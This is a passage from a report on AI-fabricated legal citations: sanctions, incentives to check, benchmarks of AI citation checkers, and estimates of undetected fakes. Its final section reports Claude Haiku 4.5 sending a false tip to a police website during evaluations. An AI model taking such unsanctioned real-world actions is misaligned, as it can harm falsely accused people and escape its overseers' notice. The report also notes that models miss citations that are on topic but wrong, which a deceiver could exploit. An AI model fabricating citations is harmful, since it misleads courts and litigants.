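|---|---|---|
| *Williams v. Honl* | Yes | Just over $8,000 in fees for the opponent |
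| *Support Community v. MPH International* | Yes | Fees for the opponent; the filer could not replace the fake citations with new ones |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | No | A $10,000 sanction, all of it payable to the court |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* | One defendant joined in only after others had reported them | No fees for that defendant |

These awards give an opponent a reason to report a fake and document it carefully, but much less reason to start looking for one. Suppose checking every citation in a brief costs $600 and one brief in 50 contains a fake. A lawyer who checks 50 briefs spends $30,000 to find it. If the court reimburses the $600 spent on that brief and the cost of dealing with the fake, the lawyer or the clients still lose the $29,400 spent on the other 49.

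Unlike a whistleblower's share of a large recovery, a fee award based on hours worked can't cover unsuccessful searches, so it avoids the excessive searching that Landes and Posner feared but risks too little. A lawyer's larger incentive to check is usually to win the case. Lawyers have to read an important precedent the other side cites anyway to answer it, and showing that it doesn't exist may win the argument.

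Some judges have tried to make lawyers responsible for checking their opponents' citations. The judge in *Nuvola* wrote that the court shouldn't be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases, and reminded both sides to check each other's citations. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a federal appeals court said that the opposing lawyers' failure to notice an imaginary quotation gave it pause. But neither court punished the lawyers who had missed the fakes, so lawyers who don't check risk little more than an embarrassing hearing and perhaps the loss of a fee award.

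An opponent who finds false AI output in a filing can warn the lawyer who filed it before telling the judge. In April 2026 the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner notified Sullivan & Cromwell of errors in an emergency motion, and Sullivan & Cromwell reported them to the court and corrected them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer did nothing after receiving such a warning. The lawyers who had sent it then wrote to the judge, who eventually entered a default judgment against the warned lawyer's client. A less scrupulous opponent could offer silence in exchange for a better settlement, which would leave the judge to find the false output without help.

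### Opponents without lawyers

Someone without a lawyer has as much to gain from exposing a fake case as anyone else, but may not know that AI invents cases. Checking can also be difficult in the United States because no free service holds all court decisions, even though they are public. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search and that the official federal system charges by the page.

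CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has gaps, so a person who can't find a decision there can't tell whether it is fake or merely missing. Canada has a free national database that is generally complete for decisions since 2001, and one tribunal there said that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search.

Fee awards do little to help a person without a lawyer, who has no lawyer's bill to recover, and they also work poorly against such a person. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York judges have not imposed large fines on non-lawyers who file fakes. An opposing lawyer who finds the fakes may therefore gain nothing beyond winning the argument. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person in the case able to check.

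*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the Free Law Project builds for anyone to use. These could help people without lawyers check their own filings as well as their opponents'.

### How well AI systems check citations

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts to find out how much of this work AI could take over. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022, when lawyers were unlikely to have used language models, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. Some citations matched no case or paired one case's name with another's reference. Others gave the wrong page, changed a word or two in a quotation, or misstated what the court had decided. Language models wrote the other 300 excerpts, which described court decisions, and most of these descriptions were wrong.

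An AI agent could search legal databases and the web, read decisions and keep a record of what it had checked. F1, also used in Elasky and colleagues' debate experiments, combines recall (the share of errors the checker found) with precision (the share of its alarms that were correct).

| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025 version), without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
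| GPT-5 (August 2025 version), as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

For every 100 errors, the GPT-5 agent would find about 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. A court with clerks to review the alarms might prefer the GPT-5 agent, while a lawyer about to accuse an opponent might prefer Claude Code. Both would probably be less precise on real filings. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contained an error, and when errors are rarer, a larger share of the alarms is false.

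Some failures came from gaps in the databases. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of the 132 genuine citations in the test that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two-thirds. Page numbers were the hardest to check, partly because free copies of decisions often lack them, and GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong ones. The agent also reached its limit of 30 steps per excerpt in 29.5% of the tests, so a higher limit might have raised its recall.

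Newer models still miss subtle errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models notice when a lawyer cites a real case for a point it doesn't support. At high effort, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of wrong page references in court opinions and 18% in briefs. When models missed an error, they had accepted the citation because the case was on the right topic, without confirming what was on the cited page. A deliberate deceiver could exploit this weakness by citing real cases that are on topic but don't support the claim.

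Nonexistent cases are easier to detect, and most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested found more than 80% of them. A court could run such a check on every filing before the judge or the opponent spends time on it. As with patents, the argument for waiting until an opponent objects weakens as checking gets easier. The check would also protect unrepresented people, whose opponents' citations might otherwise go unexamined.

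### Have sanctions deterred anyone?

Langham's figures show that US cases multiplied while courts were imposing sanctions:

| Year | US cases | Monetary sanctions | Disciplinary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | – | – |
| 2024 | 37 | – | – |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026, to July 27 | 668 | 58 | 21 |

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal court reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there wouldn't be so many cases to cite, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Court Turns Up the Heat on Attorneys Using ChatGPT for Research*. The court disqualified the lawyers instead of fining them. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, saw no sign that the problem was easing.

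But AI use was growing too. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 used AI in their work, up from 80% a year earlier. So the number of fakes could rise even if each user became more careful. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to know how many filings people wrote with AI and how many of those contained fakes.

The usual fines look too small to persuade a lawyer who cares only about money. In 2025 the most common range was $1,000 to $5,000, which covered 37 of the 97 monetary sanctions. If checking a brief costs $300 and one unchecked brief in ten contains a fake, then even with a $5,000 fine, checking saves money only if more than 60% of the fakes lead to a fine. Disqualification and damage to a lawyer's reputation make the expected penalty considerably larger. None of these penalties can deter someone who doesn't know that the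 model might have invented a case.

The number of cases may have started to fall during 2026. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools, although some recent cases may not have reached the database yet.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues seems to point the other way. They gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of fabricated citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. But the newest of these models dates from late 2025, so later models could still explain the decline in 2026. Newer models in the experiment also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which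 makes the citations harder to check.

### The fakes that nobody reported

All these counts leave out fabrications that nobody noticed and those that the two sides corrected without a ruling. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* calculates a rate of one documented example for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. That low rate could mean that filers are careful or that detection is poor.

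Researchers have searched scientific papers for fake references without waiting for a complaint, and their results are a warning that many go uncaught. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references, and that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Courts might do better, because a lawyer may win a case by checking an opponent's references, whereas a reviewer gains little by checking an author's. Only a similar audit of randomly chosen court filings would show how much better.

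Recording who found each fake would also help estimate how many went unnoticed. Suppose opponents find 60 fakes in a set of filings, judges working separately find 40, and 24 are on both lists. The judges found 24 of the opponents' 60, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the fakes, there were 100 in total. The two lists contain 76 different fakes, so both groups missed 24. The true number missed would probably be higher, because judges and opponents both concentrate on the citations that decide a case and tend to miss the same fakes.

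### A false tip to the police

Outside court, there is often nobody to contest what an AI system says. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report what had happened, a delay the police called unacceptable.

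Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other actions that Claude models took on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An evaluator could have caught the tip as the model sent it, since Anthropic was running the model itself.

No adversary was in a position to catch this tip. Nobody is sent a copy of a police tip to dispute, the way a lawyer is sent the other side's brief and given a deadline to answer it. Even someone falsely accused in a tip would probably learn of it only when the police came to ask questions. The spam label kept this tip from being treated as an ordinary lead, but it didn't alert Anthropic that its model had sent one.
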